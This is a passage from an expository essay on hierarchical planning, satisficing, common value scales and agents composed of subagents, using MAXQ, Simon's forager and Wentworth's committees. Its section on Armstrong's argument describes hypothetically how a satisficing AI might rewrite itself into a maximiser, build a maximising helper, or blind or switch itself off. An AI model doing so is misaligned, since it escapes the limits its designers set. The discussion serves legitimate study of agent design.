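Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because it makes each subtask "context-free", meaning that the agent can solve it without any information about the task that called it. A context-free subtask has the same goal in every context, but that goal isn't a context-invariant objective because it ranks only the ways the subtask can end, not complete outcomes.

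One benefit is reuse. The taxi only has to learn once how to drive to the red square, and both Get and Put can use what it has learned.

A larger benefit is that each subtask can ignore most of the world. Dietterich points out in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that people deciding how to walk from the bedroom to the kitchen don't need to think about where their car is. Likewise, Navigate can ignore the passenger, which reduces the number of values it stores from 8,000 (500 states × 4 moves × 4 targets) to 400 (25 squares × 4 moves × 4 targets).

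Root's estimate of the reward remaining after Get can also leave out the taxi's starting square, because the taxi is always at the passenger's square when Get finishes. That reward depends only on the passenger's starting square and destination, which gives 16 cases instead of 500. This saving disappears if the agent discounts later rewards, because the value of the delivery then also depends on how long Get took.

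The simplified hierarchy stores 632 values. "Flat" learning, which treats the taxi's job as a single problem, stores 3,000, and a hierarchy with no simplification stores 14,000. Splitting the job up therefore takes more storage unless the parts can ignore much of what is going on elsewhere.

This is why every solution to the two-exit problem involves a tradeoff. If the best exit depends on the destination, the subtask needs either the destination or penalties calculated from it. If the best exit depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the rest of the task, always choosing it may require a different policy for each of the 1,024 combinations. In the extreme case, every subtask takes the whole task into account, and the planner loses the benefit of dividing the task.

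### What the experiments found

Dietterich tested the method on a harder version of the taxi task. Each move went astray 20% of the time, and the passenger had a 30% chance of choosing a new destination once the taxi had picked them up and moved one square. He averaged the results over 100 runs.

With the simplifications, MAXQ reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 actions. Flat learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level, but it then kept improving until it was optimal. MAXQ without the simplifications learned more slowly than flat learning.

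The hierarchy fell short because the passenger sometimes changed destination. Suppose the taxi is three squares from the old destination and two from the new one, with five squares between the two destinations. Navigate finishes driving to the old destination first, so the taxi travels 3 + 5 = 8 squares instead of 2. Dietterich then tried a version that gradually reduced the number of actions a subtask could take before the program chose again from the top of the graph. Once the program was choosing again after every action, the taxi performed optimally, and the change did not slow its learning.

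His second test was a 100-square maze devised by Leslie Kaelbling. The agent travels between two random squares, and the hierarchy splits the trip into stages between 12 landmarks. In one example, the route through the landmarks takes 18 steps, while the shortest route takes 10. MAXQ with simplifications learned about three times as fast as flat learning. Choosing again after every action shortened trips by about one action on average, and flat learning eventually produced trips about one action shorter still.

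The results of the third test, in a much larger maze from Parr and Russell, were less favourable to MAXQ. It learned about ten times faster than flat learning, but it needed 52,043 stored values where flat learning needed fewer than 16,704, because hardly anything in the maze was irrelevant. Dietterich also wrote a policy for this maze by hand, using information about the wider context, and was sure that it was better than any recursively optimal policy.

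These are small simulated worlds, and Dietterich tuned the settings for each learner separately. The results show that the loss from separate goals can be as little as an action or two per trip, but not that it is usually small. Dietterich himself warns that recursively optimal plans "may be much worse" than hierarchically optimal ones. In the two-exit room, the robot walks 44% further than it needs to, and the detour could easily have been longer if one exit had been more distant.

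### When separate goals are enough

The problem with exits doesn't arise if a subtask can end in only one state. If the room has one door, the quickest way to the door is part of the best route to any destination outside. Dietterich thinks this is why earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem, since their subtasks all had a single final state.

That state has to include everything that matters later. "The records are in the new database" leaves out the format they are in. Suppose the billing agent can choose between two formats, which are like the two exits. Copying the records in a simple format takes 60 hours, and the invoice module then takes 200. Copying them in a more careful format takes 80 hours, and the module then takes 150. An agent whose goal is just to copy the records chooses the simple format and uses 260 hours instead of 230.

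One subtask can also affect the next through shared resources. Dietterich gives the taxi a fuel tank, a filling station and a penalty of 20 for running out. If Navigate ignores the fuel level, which seems irrelevant to how the taxi should drive to a given square, the taxi sometimes runs out during a drive and incurs a penalty that Navigate's own estimates can't predict. Dietterich therefore assigns this penalty to Root, which decides when to refuel, and leaves Navigate with the ordinary penalty for each move. This works because the shortest route also uses the least fuel. If a faster road used more fuel, Navigate would need something like a penalty per unit of fuel, set by how scarce fuel was, to choose between them.

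The computer scientist Richard Korf gave a more general condition in the 1980s. Subgoals are *serializable* if there is an order in which an agent can always achieve them one after another without undoing any it has already achieved. Packing a suitcase and then locking the house meets this condition. Solving a Rubik's cube layer by layer does not, because someone who has finished the first layer has to disturb it temporarily to solve the rest.

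The best-known failure is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle that Gerald Sussman discussed in the 1970s. A red block sits on a blue block, and a green block stands beside them on the table. An agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The goal is a tower with blue on green and green on red, and these two conditions are the natural subgoals.

If the agent starts with "blue on green", it moves the red block to the table and puts the blue block on the green one. To get green onto red, it must then take the blue block off again, undoing the subgoal it has just achieved. If it starts with "green on red" instead, it can do that in one move, but the blue block is now at the bottom of the pile. The agent then needs at least four more moves, two of them to take the green and red blocks off again. The best solution takes three moves: red to the table, green onto red,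 blue onto green.

That solution achieves "green on red" first and never undoes it. The subgoal has two endings, one with the red block still on the blue block and one with it on the table. The first takes one move and leaves four, while the second takes two and leaves one. An agent that looks only at the subgoal takes the quicker ending and needs five moves in total instead of three, just as the robot takes the nearer exit. Penalties of 4 and 1 on the two endings would again correct the choice. But no penalties can fix the order that begins with "blue on green", because however the agent got the blue block there, it has to take it off again before it can move the green one. So a planner also needs some way to choose the order of its subgoals, and it can't find a good order by considering each subgoal alone.

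### Interrupting a subtask and committing to one

The taxi did better when the program reconsidered its choice after every action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that a rule of this kind never makes performance worse, provided the agent has the right values to compare. They call a subroutine an *option*, which consists of the states in which it can start, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping.

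Under their rule, the agent compares the value of continuing the present option to its end and then carrying on as usual with the value of stopping now and choosing again. It makes this comparison at each step, and stops if stopping is worth more. The resulting behaviour is at least as good from every state as it would be without interruptions, and strictly better from any state with some chance of an interruption.

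The proof proceeds one interruption at a time. The agent switches only where switching and then behaving as before has a higher expected total than continuing. The first interruption therefore can't lower the expected total, and the same reasoning applies to each later one.

In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open area by going from landmark to landmark. If it goes all the way to each landmark, the trip takes 600 steps. If it may interrupt each leg before reaching the landmark, it cuts the corners and takes 474. The shortest possible trip takes 425, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 unnecessary steps. In another example, the agent pushes a weight along a line using one option that brings it to rest halfway and another that brings it to rest at the end. Without interruption, the weight has to stop almost completely in the middle, and the task takes over 200 steps. With interruption,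 it takes 121. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) later extended interruption to problems in which the agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting later rewards.

Interruption helps only if the planner has a better subtask to switch to. If the robot's only way out is a subtask called "leave the room", stopping it halfway and starting it again still leads to exit A. If the programmer provides two subtasks, "leave by A" and "leave by B", the level above can compare 3 + 10 for A with 5 + 4 for B and choose B at the start.

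The rule also depends on values for the whole task. When the agent cuts a corner, the system has compared the remaining distance to the final goal along two routes. The option, a simple controller that steers towards one landmark, hasn't changed. So a planner can use the overall objective at every step without building it into the controllers that steer.

*Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* (2011), by Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, describes a robot planner that chooses an outline of the whole job, commits to it, and works out the first part in detail. The robot starts acting before the planner has worked out the later parts.

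Planners give each subtask its own goal to reduce the amount of search. Three choices at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion possible sequences. If an outline divides the job into four parts of five steps each, the planner has only 3⁵ = 243 sequences to consider for each part, or 972 in total, plus the search needed to choose the outline.

Committing early to an outline is a mistake when working out the details would change which outline is best. Suppose the billing agent estimates 300 hours for one outline and 320 for another, and commits to the first. After 50 hours it finds that the first will take 400 in total. If it can switch and start over, it finishes in 370 hours, 50 more than if it had chosen the second outline at the start. If its first step was to delete the old database, it may not be able to switch at all. Early commitment is therefore a much better policy for a robot tidying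 a kitchen, which can usually put things back, than for an agent whose early steps are irreversible.

### The objective at the root

Defenders of a common standard can reply to all these examples that hierarchical planners have one objective and merely save effort in applying it. They can point out that the taxi earns its 20 points at Root, and that a learner that ignored those points would gain nothing by delivering a passenger. The penalties that fix the two-exit room are also values of the whole task in another form. And Navigate, Get and Put all subtract 1 point for every move, so the subtasks share a common penalty scale.

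The reply is right about the length of one task. But when subtasks affect each other, something has to account for those effects, and the examples that do this well all use a standard for the complete result. The robot that ignores its destination walks 13 steps instead of 9. Separate goals are enough only if the subtasks hardly interact, or if whoever chose the goals already allowed for the interactions.

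It is a weaker defence of the claim that the agent itself must hold the standard, largely because the answer depends on what counts as the agent. The complete taxi program learns from the final result because it includes Root. Navigate, which makes most of the moves, doesn't use that result and would drive the same way if passengers were worth nothing. The top of the hierarchy can also be outside the program. A programmer who has worked out the two penalties could replace Root with a fixed instruction to leave the room and then go to the destination, and the robot would still take 9 steps. Similarly, the top is outside the language model when a person or a short program gives it one small step of a job at a time.

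But someone still had to work out those penalties, and in MAXQ a programmer also drew the task graph. An agent that divides up unfamiliar tasks for itself has to judge which subgoals to pursue, in what order, and how each should end. The Sussman anomaly shows that it can't do this by considering each subgoal separately. So the more planning an agent does without help, the stronger the case that at least one part of it must represent the purpose of the whole task. That part could be small, and its standard could come from a contract.

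These planners don't need an objective that outlasts the task. Kaelbling's maze has 100 possible destinations, which Dietterich treats as 100 different problems, and the agent uses the same routes between landmarks for all of them. Sutton and colleagues likewise gave an agent eight options for walking between the rooms of a building, and used the same eight when they moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room. After the move, the agent also needed single steps, because no option ended at the new goal.

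These agents carry over from one task to the next their skill in reaching places and a tendency to avoid wasted steps. Neither leads them to keep pursuing an old destination once they have a new one, or to do worse on today's trip to improve tomorrow's. A designer could change this by rewarding total performance over many trips and letting the taxi save fuel on one trip for use on another. The taxi would then need a standard that covers several trips, because the designer would have combined them into one larger task.

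## Planners that aim for good enough

The taxi always tries to maximize its total score. Another kind of agent stops looking for a better plan once it has one that meets set requirements. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, and he argued that a satisficing agent can meet several needs without deciding how much one is worth relative to another.

### Simon's foraging organism

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon concentrated on the chooser's limits and promised a sequel about its environment. The sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), describes an organism that needs only food and lives on a bare surface with a few scattered heaps of it, each big enough for a meal. The organism wanders at random until it sees a heap, goes straight to it, eats, and rests if it has time to spare.

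To calculate its chance of survival, Simon treats the surface as a network of paths. Suppose d = 10 paths lead on from each junction, the organism can see v = 3 moves ahead, and a junction has food with probability p = 1/10,000. Each move brings dᵛ = 1,000 new junctions into view. A meal lasts the organism H = 103 moves, but it needs three of them to reach any food it sees, so it has 100 moves in which to spot some. It therefore sees n = (H − v)dᵛ = 100,000 new junctions in time. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − p)ⁿ, so its chance of living until the next meal is

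P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With these numbers, it has about one chance in 22,000 of starving before the next meal. An organism that could see only the junction it was standing on would find food within 100 moves about 1% of the time.

Simon then gives the organism other needs, such as water. The organism takes about 13.5 moves on average to find and reach a heap of food. If it can store enough food for 157 moves, it can wait 54 moves after a meal before it starts looking and still have enough for another 103. Finding food then takes 13.5 of every 67.5 moves, or 20% of its time. If water and a third need each take as much, 40% of its time is still free. Simon concludes that such an organism needs no utility function and no procedure for working out how much of one good makes up for the loss of another.

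An organism that is both hungry and thirsty has to choose which need to meet first. It could start with whichever store, food or water, will run out sooner. This rule compares food with water only by how long each will last, and it doesn't imply that enough food would make up for dying of thirst.

The argument depends on a generous environment. If the organism could see only two moves ahead, its chance of starving before the next meal would rise from one in 22,000 to 36%. The organism also never has to accept danger to eat. If an animal's only food grows where predators hunt, a hunger threshold alone is not enough to determine how much risk a meal is worth.

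### The same thresholds with 100 hours and with 60

Suppose a project needs 6 units of A and 7 units of B, and x hours spent on either produce √x units of it. The agent needs 36 hours for A and 49 for B, so with 100 hours it can meet both thresholds and have 15 hours left. It doesn't need an exchange rate between A and B, because it never has to give up one for the other. Agents with ample resources can usually be a little wasteful too. If this agent uses the first workable method it finds for A, and that method takes 50 hours instead of 36, it still meets both thresholds with an hour left.

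With 60 hours it can't meet both thresholds, and they give it no guidance about which to sacrifice. If its standard only separates adequate projects from inadequate ones, every plan it has left is equally bad, including doing nothing. It needs some further rule, and different rules give quite different results:

| Rule for dividing 60 hours | Units of A | Units of B |
|---|---|---|
| Meet A's threshold first | 6.0 | 4.9 |
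| Meet B's threshold first | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Lower both thresholds by the same percentage | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Maximise A + B | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Maximise A + 2B | 3.5 | 6.9 |

None of these plans dominates another. A fixed priority is the simplest rule, since the agent needs to know only which threshold comes first. But the agent then ignores how much it gives up with each choice. When B comes first, moving the last five hours from B to A would lose 0.37 units of B and gain 0.68 units of A, but the agent won't do it, however useful A might be.

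Lowering the thresholds mostly replaces one comparison with another, because somebody still has to decide which shortfall is more acceptable. The agent could lower both thresholds by 16%, as in the table, or keep A's and lower B's to 4.9, which has the same result as putting A first.

An exchange rate between A and B works for every budget, but only if partial results are worth something. If the company can use A only when all 6 units are ready and B only when all 7 are, then the plan that maximises A + B produces nothing useful. The agent should finish one part and abandon the other. To choose between them, it needs to know only which finished part the company prefers, unless the results are uncertain, in which case it also needs to know by how much.

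### Does one body need one currency?

Some biologists think an animal needs a common scale even when its life is fairly easy, because all its needs share one body. An animal can't walk towards food and towards water in the opposite direction at the same time. McFarland and Sibly's *The behavioural final common path* (1975) is a well-known source for this argument. Spurrett's *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims* (2014) summarises the idea that where control of the body narrows to a bottleneck, a single representation of value is more likely to help determine which need the animal acts on.

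The bottleneck shows that something must select one action at a time, but the selector doesn't have to measure competing needs on one scale. A traffic light lets one road go at a time without comparing the drivers' reasons for travelling. Spurrett gives the example of the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other sea slugs. While it lays its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. This saves the eggs without the slug having to compare the value of a meal with the value of offspring.

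Shizgal and Conover's experiment with rats provides better evidence for a common scale. They let rats choose between taste rewards and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats' choices depended on how much of the other reward they had to give up, and they valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. A simple priority rule wouldn't produce that sum. The researchers inferred that the rats' brains represent both rewards on one dimension.

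Brain imaging seems to support the same conclusion. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) combined earlier studies and concluded that one part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is the main area that represents value on a common scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) disputes the idea of a common currency, but it describes a study in which activity in this region tracked the rate at which people traded money for views of attractive faces.

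A brain region's activity can track value without determining the choice. Researchers can test whether a region affects choices by disabling it, and the results are mixed. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect from switching off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a neighbouring area that many neuroscientists associate with value. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but studies that damaged or inactivated it have had conflicting results.

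Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not normally calculate economic values at all. They note that a more valuable option also attracts more attention and prompts more vigorous movement, so neurons that respond to it may be tracking something other than value. In one early study, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. That pattern looks more like the result of a comparison than a value used to make one. They propose a stricter test, in which neurons that encode value should respond to two novel offers of 0.1 ml of juice, presented together, as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

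They also describe how a group can choose well without anyone calculating an overall value. A bee swarm looking for a new home sends out scouts. The possible sites differ in about 20 ways, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators, but each scout checks only three or four and judges those badly. Scouts that find a good enough site advertise it to the others, competing for followers until one site wins. No bee has to work out how much sunlight is worth a given amount of safety. An observer could still find signals in the swarm that correlate with site quality.

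### Consistent choices without a stored value, and the reverse

A common currency, like an objective, can be something an agent consults or only a description that fits its choices. An agent can choose consistently without consulting one. Hayden and Niv consider a learner with four possible actions, which bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It strengthens the actions that turn out better than expected and weakens the others, and it may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes three drops, as an agent that maximised juice would. But the weights don't record that two drops are better than one, so if both three-drop actions became impossible, the agent would have to learn again which of the other two to prefer.

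Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that this learner does use a common currency while it is learning, because the rewards that adjust its weights put food, safety and everything else on one scale. That seems right, but it supports a claim about how the learner acquired its habits, not about what it uses to choose. The difference may be small for an animal, which learns all its life, but a program whose training has finished can act on its weights without any further access to the rewards.

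In the opposite case, a chooser has a common scale but makes inconsistent choices. Sripada describes an employer with two equally attractive candidates, one with a better personality and one with a better work ethic. When another candidate with a good personality applies, the two similar candidates tend to split the chance that one of them had, so the odds of being chosen change from 50–50 to roughly 25–25–50. This can happen even if the employer adds up value on a single scale. Suppose the employer's attention moves at random between personality and work ethic, and the first candidate to collect enough advantages gets the job. The hardworking candidate alone gains when attention is on work ethic, while the other two share the gains from personality. A value stored in the brain therefore wouldn't guarantee a stable ranking.

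Separate standards for each context can work well until someone has to choose between options from different contexts. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options more often brought a reward and, separately, which of two others less often brought a punishment. Later they had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to make the mistake of picking the punishing option, apparently because it had been the right choice in its own pair.

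Sripada concedes that people who use shortcuts don't choose directly by each option's overall value. But he thinks they select the shortcuts by weighing accuracy against time and effort. If so, a satisficer may need a common standard to decide when satisficing is good enough. For a single project, the client or a designer could make that decision once and tell the agent to accept the first plan that meets the contract.

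### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

A different objection is that satisficing won't last in an agent that can rewrite itself. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that values paperclips and accepts any plan that produces an expected nine of them, such as a 90% chance of making ten. Because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, creating a maximiser is generally at least as good a way to get paperclips as creating another satisficer. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, its simplest way to reach its target is to become a maximiser.

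A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, because she would then hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

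One reply in the discussion is that Sally could instead decide before the toss to refuse the 9 paperclips, and keep to that decision. Armstrong takes this to mean that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would often behave like a maximiser already. But it would do so only when that is necessary to meet its target. If Sally's target were 8.5, accepting either prize would meet it, and she would not need to rewrite herself or refuse anything.

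The more serious part of the objection is that a satisficer has no reason to avoid rewriting itself. It is indifferent among all the plans that meet its target, and one of those plans may be to become a maximiser. Another may be to build a maximising helper that continues after the satisficer has met its target. Its choice then depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks the fastest acceptable plan, as one commenter suggests, it is maximising speed.

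Several people in the discussion proposed capping the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. Without the cap, a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meets Armstrong's target, because its expected value is 10, even though the agent will almost certainly get nothing. An agent with capped utility would reject the gamble and make 9 paperclips. But it would still be a maximiser, because it could always become slightly more certain that it had all 9, for example by counting them again. Capping certainty as well, at a level such as 95%, would stop the recounting but bring back the ties.

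Requiring the expected value to stay at or above the target doesn't help. Armstrong points out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its expectation would never drop without new information.

Another approach is to aim at the target exactly instead of treating it as a minimum. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies algorithms that make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. If Sally's number were 8.75, she could plan to toss another coin after winning, and take the 9 paperclips on heads and the 10 on tails. If she became a maximiser, she would miss the target. However, many plans can have the same expected number of paperclips and very different side effects, so the planner still needs a rule for choosing among them.

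Armstrong argues that two thresholds reduce to one, so a satisficer with several goals is not necessarily safer, even though maximising one goal could ruin another. If the agent wants U₁ above N₁ and U₂ above N₂, it can keep the expected value of the smaller margin, min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), above zero. When outcomes are uncertain, this is stricter than meeting each threshold on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the project with thresholds of 6 units of A and 7 of B gets 4 of A and 11 of B, or 10 of A and 5 of B. On average it gets 7 of A and 8 of B, which is enough of both, but the smaller margin is −2 either way.

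The merged version can also hide an exchange rate between A and B that the original thresholds did not contain. If the agent has only 60 hours and makes the smaller margin as large as possible, it produces about 4.95 units of A and 5.95 of B. Measuring B in half-units, which makes its threshold 14, changes the result to 4.5 of A and 6.3 of B in the old units.

Armstrong's argument is strongest against an agent that already ranks every number of paperclips but stops early. Simon's organism has no such ranking, so once it has eaten enough, it has nothing left to maximise except perhaps its certainty of staying fed. The argument also doesn't imply that an agent has to become a maximiser to finish a long task, since a satisficer that can't rewrite itself may still deliver a good billing system.

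### How much slack, and how steady the thresholds

The 15 spare hours in the project with A and B would be enough if the agent knew exactly how long the work would take, but usually it has only estimates. Suppose the time needed follows a bell curve with a mean of 85 hours and a standard deviation of 10 hours. With 100 hours available, the agent has a 93% chance of meeting both thresholds. For a 99% chance, it needs about 108 hours, or 23 spare hours.

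This assumes the agent can use the spare hours wherever they are needed. If A and B have separate budgets and equal, independent uncertainty, the agent needs about 36 spare hours in total for the same 99% chance, because hours left over from A can't be used for B. Sharing the spare hours doesn't require an exchange rate between A and B, because the agent can give them to whichever part is unfinished. It doesn't need a rule for sacrificing one part unless the spare hours run out.

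A satisficer needs enough slack to cover its mistakes, bad luck and the extra resources it uses by accepting the first adequate method it finds. More slack makes a shortage less likely but can't rule one out, so an agent on a long project should have a rule for handling one. A simple order of priority may be enough if shortages are rare.

The thresholds can move to some extent. In Simon's theory, people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when such options are hard to find. Suppose the agent has finished A and B in 85 hours, and the company then raises A's threshold from 6 to 7. The extra unit takes 13 hours, for a total of 98, which is within the original budget. Raising the threshold to 8 would bring the total to 113. If the company instead replaced A with something entirely different that required the same number of units and also took 36 hours, the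 total would be 121.

Lower thresholds save hours, but an agent that lowers them whenever it meets difficulty may finish with something useless. If it cuts both thresholds by 2% after each of 40 setbacks, it will be aiming for only 2.7 units of A and 3.1 of B. To prevent this, the project needs a minimum that setbacks don't change. If the company can't use less than 5 units of A and 6 of B, the agent can adjust its targets above those levels as long as the budget allows. The minimum has to stay in place until delivery unless the company's needs change, but the contract can set it, and the next project can have a different one.

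## Agents built from parts with separate goals

The planners and satisficers described so far each had one standard, even if they made most decisions without using it. An agent can also consist of several parts with different goals, none of which is responsible for the whole result. The billing agent might have one part whose goal concerns only customer records and another whose goal concerns only invoice features. Both parts draw on the same 1,000 hours, so they need some way to share them.

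### One part overrides another

The simplest arrangement is a fixed order of priority. Rodney Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) describes a robot built in layers. The lowest layer keeps it from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the one above that sends it to distant places. All the layers run at once. A higher layer can replace some of the signals inside a lower one, and if the higher layer fails, the lower ones keep working.

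Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from people's offices. The part that found cans drove Herbert up to one but sent no signal to the arm that a can was there. Instead, the arm's controller monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning. Because each part reacted to what another had just done, Herbert could complete a sequence of steps that no part of it represented as a whole. Its designers had worked out beforehand which reactions would result in Herbert collecting a can.

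A fixed order works well if the goal of the part with priority is easily met. For example, a part that avoids collisions has nothing to do on an open floor. But suppose two parts share 100 hours, with the returns of 8√x and 6√y used earlier. If the first part has priority and no limit on the hours it uses, it takes all 100, and the total return is 80 instead of the maximum of 100. If it stops after 25 hours, the total is 40 + 52 = 92. The designer therefore has to know in advance that the first part will stop soon enough.

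### A coordinator sets a price

Under a price system, a coordinator announces a price per hour, and each part buys hours as long as the next one brings it more than the price. At a price of p, the two parts buy 16/p² and 9/p² hours. The budget is 100 hours. At a price of 0.4, total demand is 100 + 56 = 156 hours, and at 0.6 it is 44 + 25 = 69. At 0.5, the parts buy 64 and 36 hours, which is the best split, and the price equals the shadow price calculated earlier. The coordinator can find this price without knowing what either part produces, by raising the price when demand exceeds the budget and lowering it when hours are left over.

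The parts relied on a common standard to reach the best split, because the numbers 8 and 6 already put both returns on one scale. If the second part measured its output in units half as large, its return would be 12√y. The price that uses up the budget would rise to 0.72, and the split would change to 31 hours for the first part and 69 for the second, even though the work would be the same.

The coordinator can avoid a common scale by giving each part tokens that can only buy hours. The initial division of tokens then replaces the weights. Suppose there are 100 hours of programming and 100 of testing. Whatever the prices, the features part does best by spending three quarters of its tokens on programming and the rest on testing, and the records part does best by doing the reverse. If each starts with half the tokens, the features part gets 75 hours of programming and 25 of testing, and the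 records part gets the remainder. If the features part starts with 80% of the tokens, it gets about 92 hours of programming and 57 of testing. Both results are Pareto-efficient, so whoever hands out the tokens decides which part's goal counts for more.

Researchers use similar methods for weakly coupled Markov decision processes, which are separate tasks linked only by shared resources. Ten tasks with ten states each have 10 billion joint states, but a planner that can solve them one at a time has to consider only 100 states. In *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (1998), Meuleau and colleagues solved the tasks separately and then used rules of thumb to divide the resources, which let them handle problems with thousands of tasks. Another approach, which Adelman and Mersereau analyse in *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2008), replaces the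 limit on a resource with a price. The value calculated this way is at least as high as the best achievable value, and it can be higher because the price may keep demand within the limit only on average.

Suppose two parts share one machine. Each independently has a 50% chance of needing it on any given day, a use is worth 10, and neither part can wait. Average demand is one use a day, so a calculation based on average demand gives a value of 10 a day. But both parts need the machine on a quarter of days and neither does on another quarter, so the true value is 7.5 a day, or 25% less. No price helps on days when both need it, because both would pay the same. With 100 such parts and 50 machines, the loss falls to about 4%, because the needs of many parts tend to average out.

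### Every part has a veto

An agent's parts can also share control by each holding a veto. Wentworth, who co-wrote the toy coherence theorem, once defended such committees as a model of systems that waste nothing yet have no utility function.

Of the three plans from the beginning, A delivers 8 features and 95% of the records, and C delivers 10 features and 80%. If the agent has plan A and someone offers C, the records part vetoes the change. If it has C and someone offers A, the features part vetoes it. So the agent keeps whichever plan it has. Its preferences are incomplete because it neither prefers one of these plans to the other nor considers them equally good. If it considered them equally good, raising A's share of the records to 96% would make it give up C, but the features part would still veto the change.

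Nobody can exploit such a committee through a series of trades that returns it to where it started with something missing, because every change it accepts leaves at least one part better off and none worse off. Wentworth also argued that, with finitely many options, any preferences without cycles match those of some committee whose members must all agree. His main example was a financial market. The market's final holdings depend on which traders grew rich along the way, and the traders never vote to redistribute their wealth.

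### Parts that sign contracts

Wentworth later changed his mind, after Soares persuaded him that a committee like this would do better by its own standards if it made binding commitments in advance. Wentworth and Lorell explain the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with an example in which two people, John and David, choose a pizza together. They will get three offers to swap their current pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one.

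John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Their joint preferences are then complete, ranking the toppings from best to worst as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The contract might be bad for David if offers of pepperoni come much more often than offers of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making each promise binding only with some probability, which a random draw settles at the time of signing. The aim is to leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. Suppose John and David start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The right contract binds John for certain and David with a probability of 7/9:

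| Topping | Value to David | Value to John | Final chance without contract | Final chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract's only effect is to turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones. John and David each expect 3.072 instead of 3.024.

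If the draw doesn't bind David, he and John still don't rank pepperoni against anchovy. But both toppings now rank above mushroom and cheese and below sausage, so a utility function can treat them as tied. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind can improve any committee's prospects whenever the committee prefers one option to another and leaves a third unranked against both. Once no such contracts remain, the committee chooses as a single utility maximiser would.

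*Why Not Subagents?* also lists several weaknesses of the argument. It assumes that John and David are short-sighted when they consider each swap but far-sighted when they sign the contract. That combination makes sense if a designer or a training process sets up the parts beforehand. The two may also disagree about which offers are likely, so no pair of probabilities suits both. They might still agree on a bet, as Critch's two principals in effect do when their weights shift with the weather. Bargaining can also break down even when there is something to gain.

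### Looking ahead and remembering

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safe to shut down, replies that the loss comes from the short-sighted veto rule. Suppose the two have a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. If they judge each swap separately, they keep the mushroom. An agent with the same incomplete preferences could instead compare the mushroom with the pizza it would have after both swaps. It would rule out keeping the mushroom because pepperoni is better for both, and it wouldn't need to rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni.

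An agent that chooses freely between unranked options can end up with a worse plan than the one it started with. If it prefers plan A to plan B but ranks neither against plan C, it might switch from A to C and then from C to B. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each decision, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable from its current position and drops any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point. It may then pick any plan that remains. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never knowingly ends up with less than it could have had. This is true even when outcomes are uncertain, if the agent uses a suitable method of planning ahead.

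The agent therefore has to remember something about its past options. In the example, when it reaches C, it must know that it gave up A. It doesn't need to remember the whole history. If it has turned down both A and B, anything worse than B is also worse than A, so remembering A is enough. It also has to remember which option it picked. Suppose the billing agent doesn't rank the company's own server against rented servers, and tosses a coin to choose between them in each of its 120 sessions. It will switch about 60 times. If each switch takes 20 hours, switching alone will take about 1,200 hours, which is more than its budget of 1,000.

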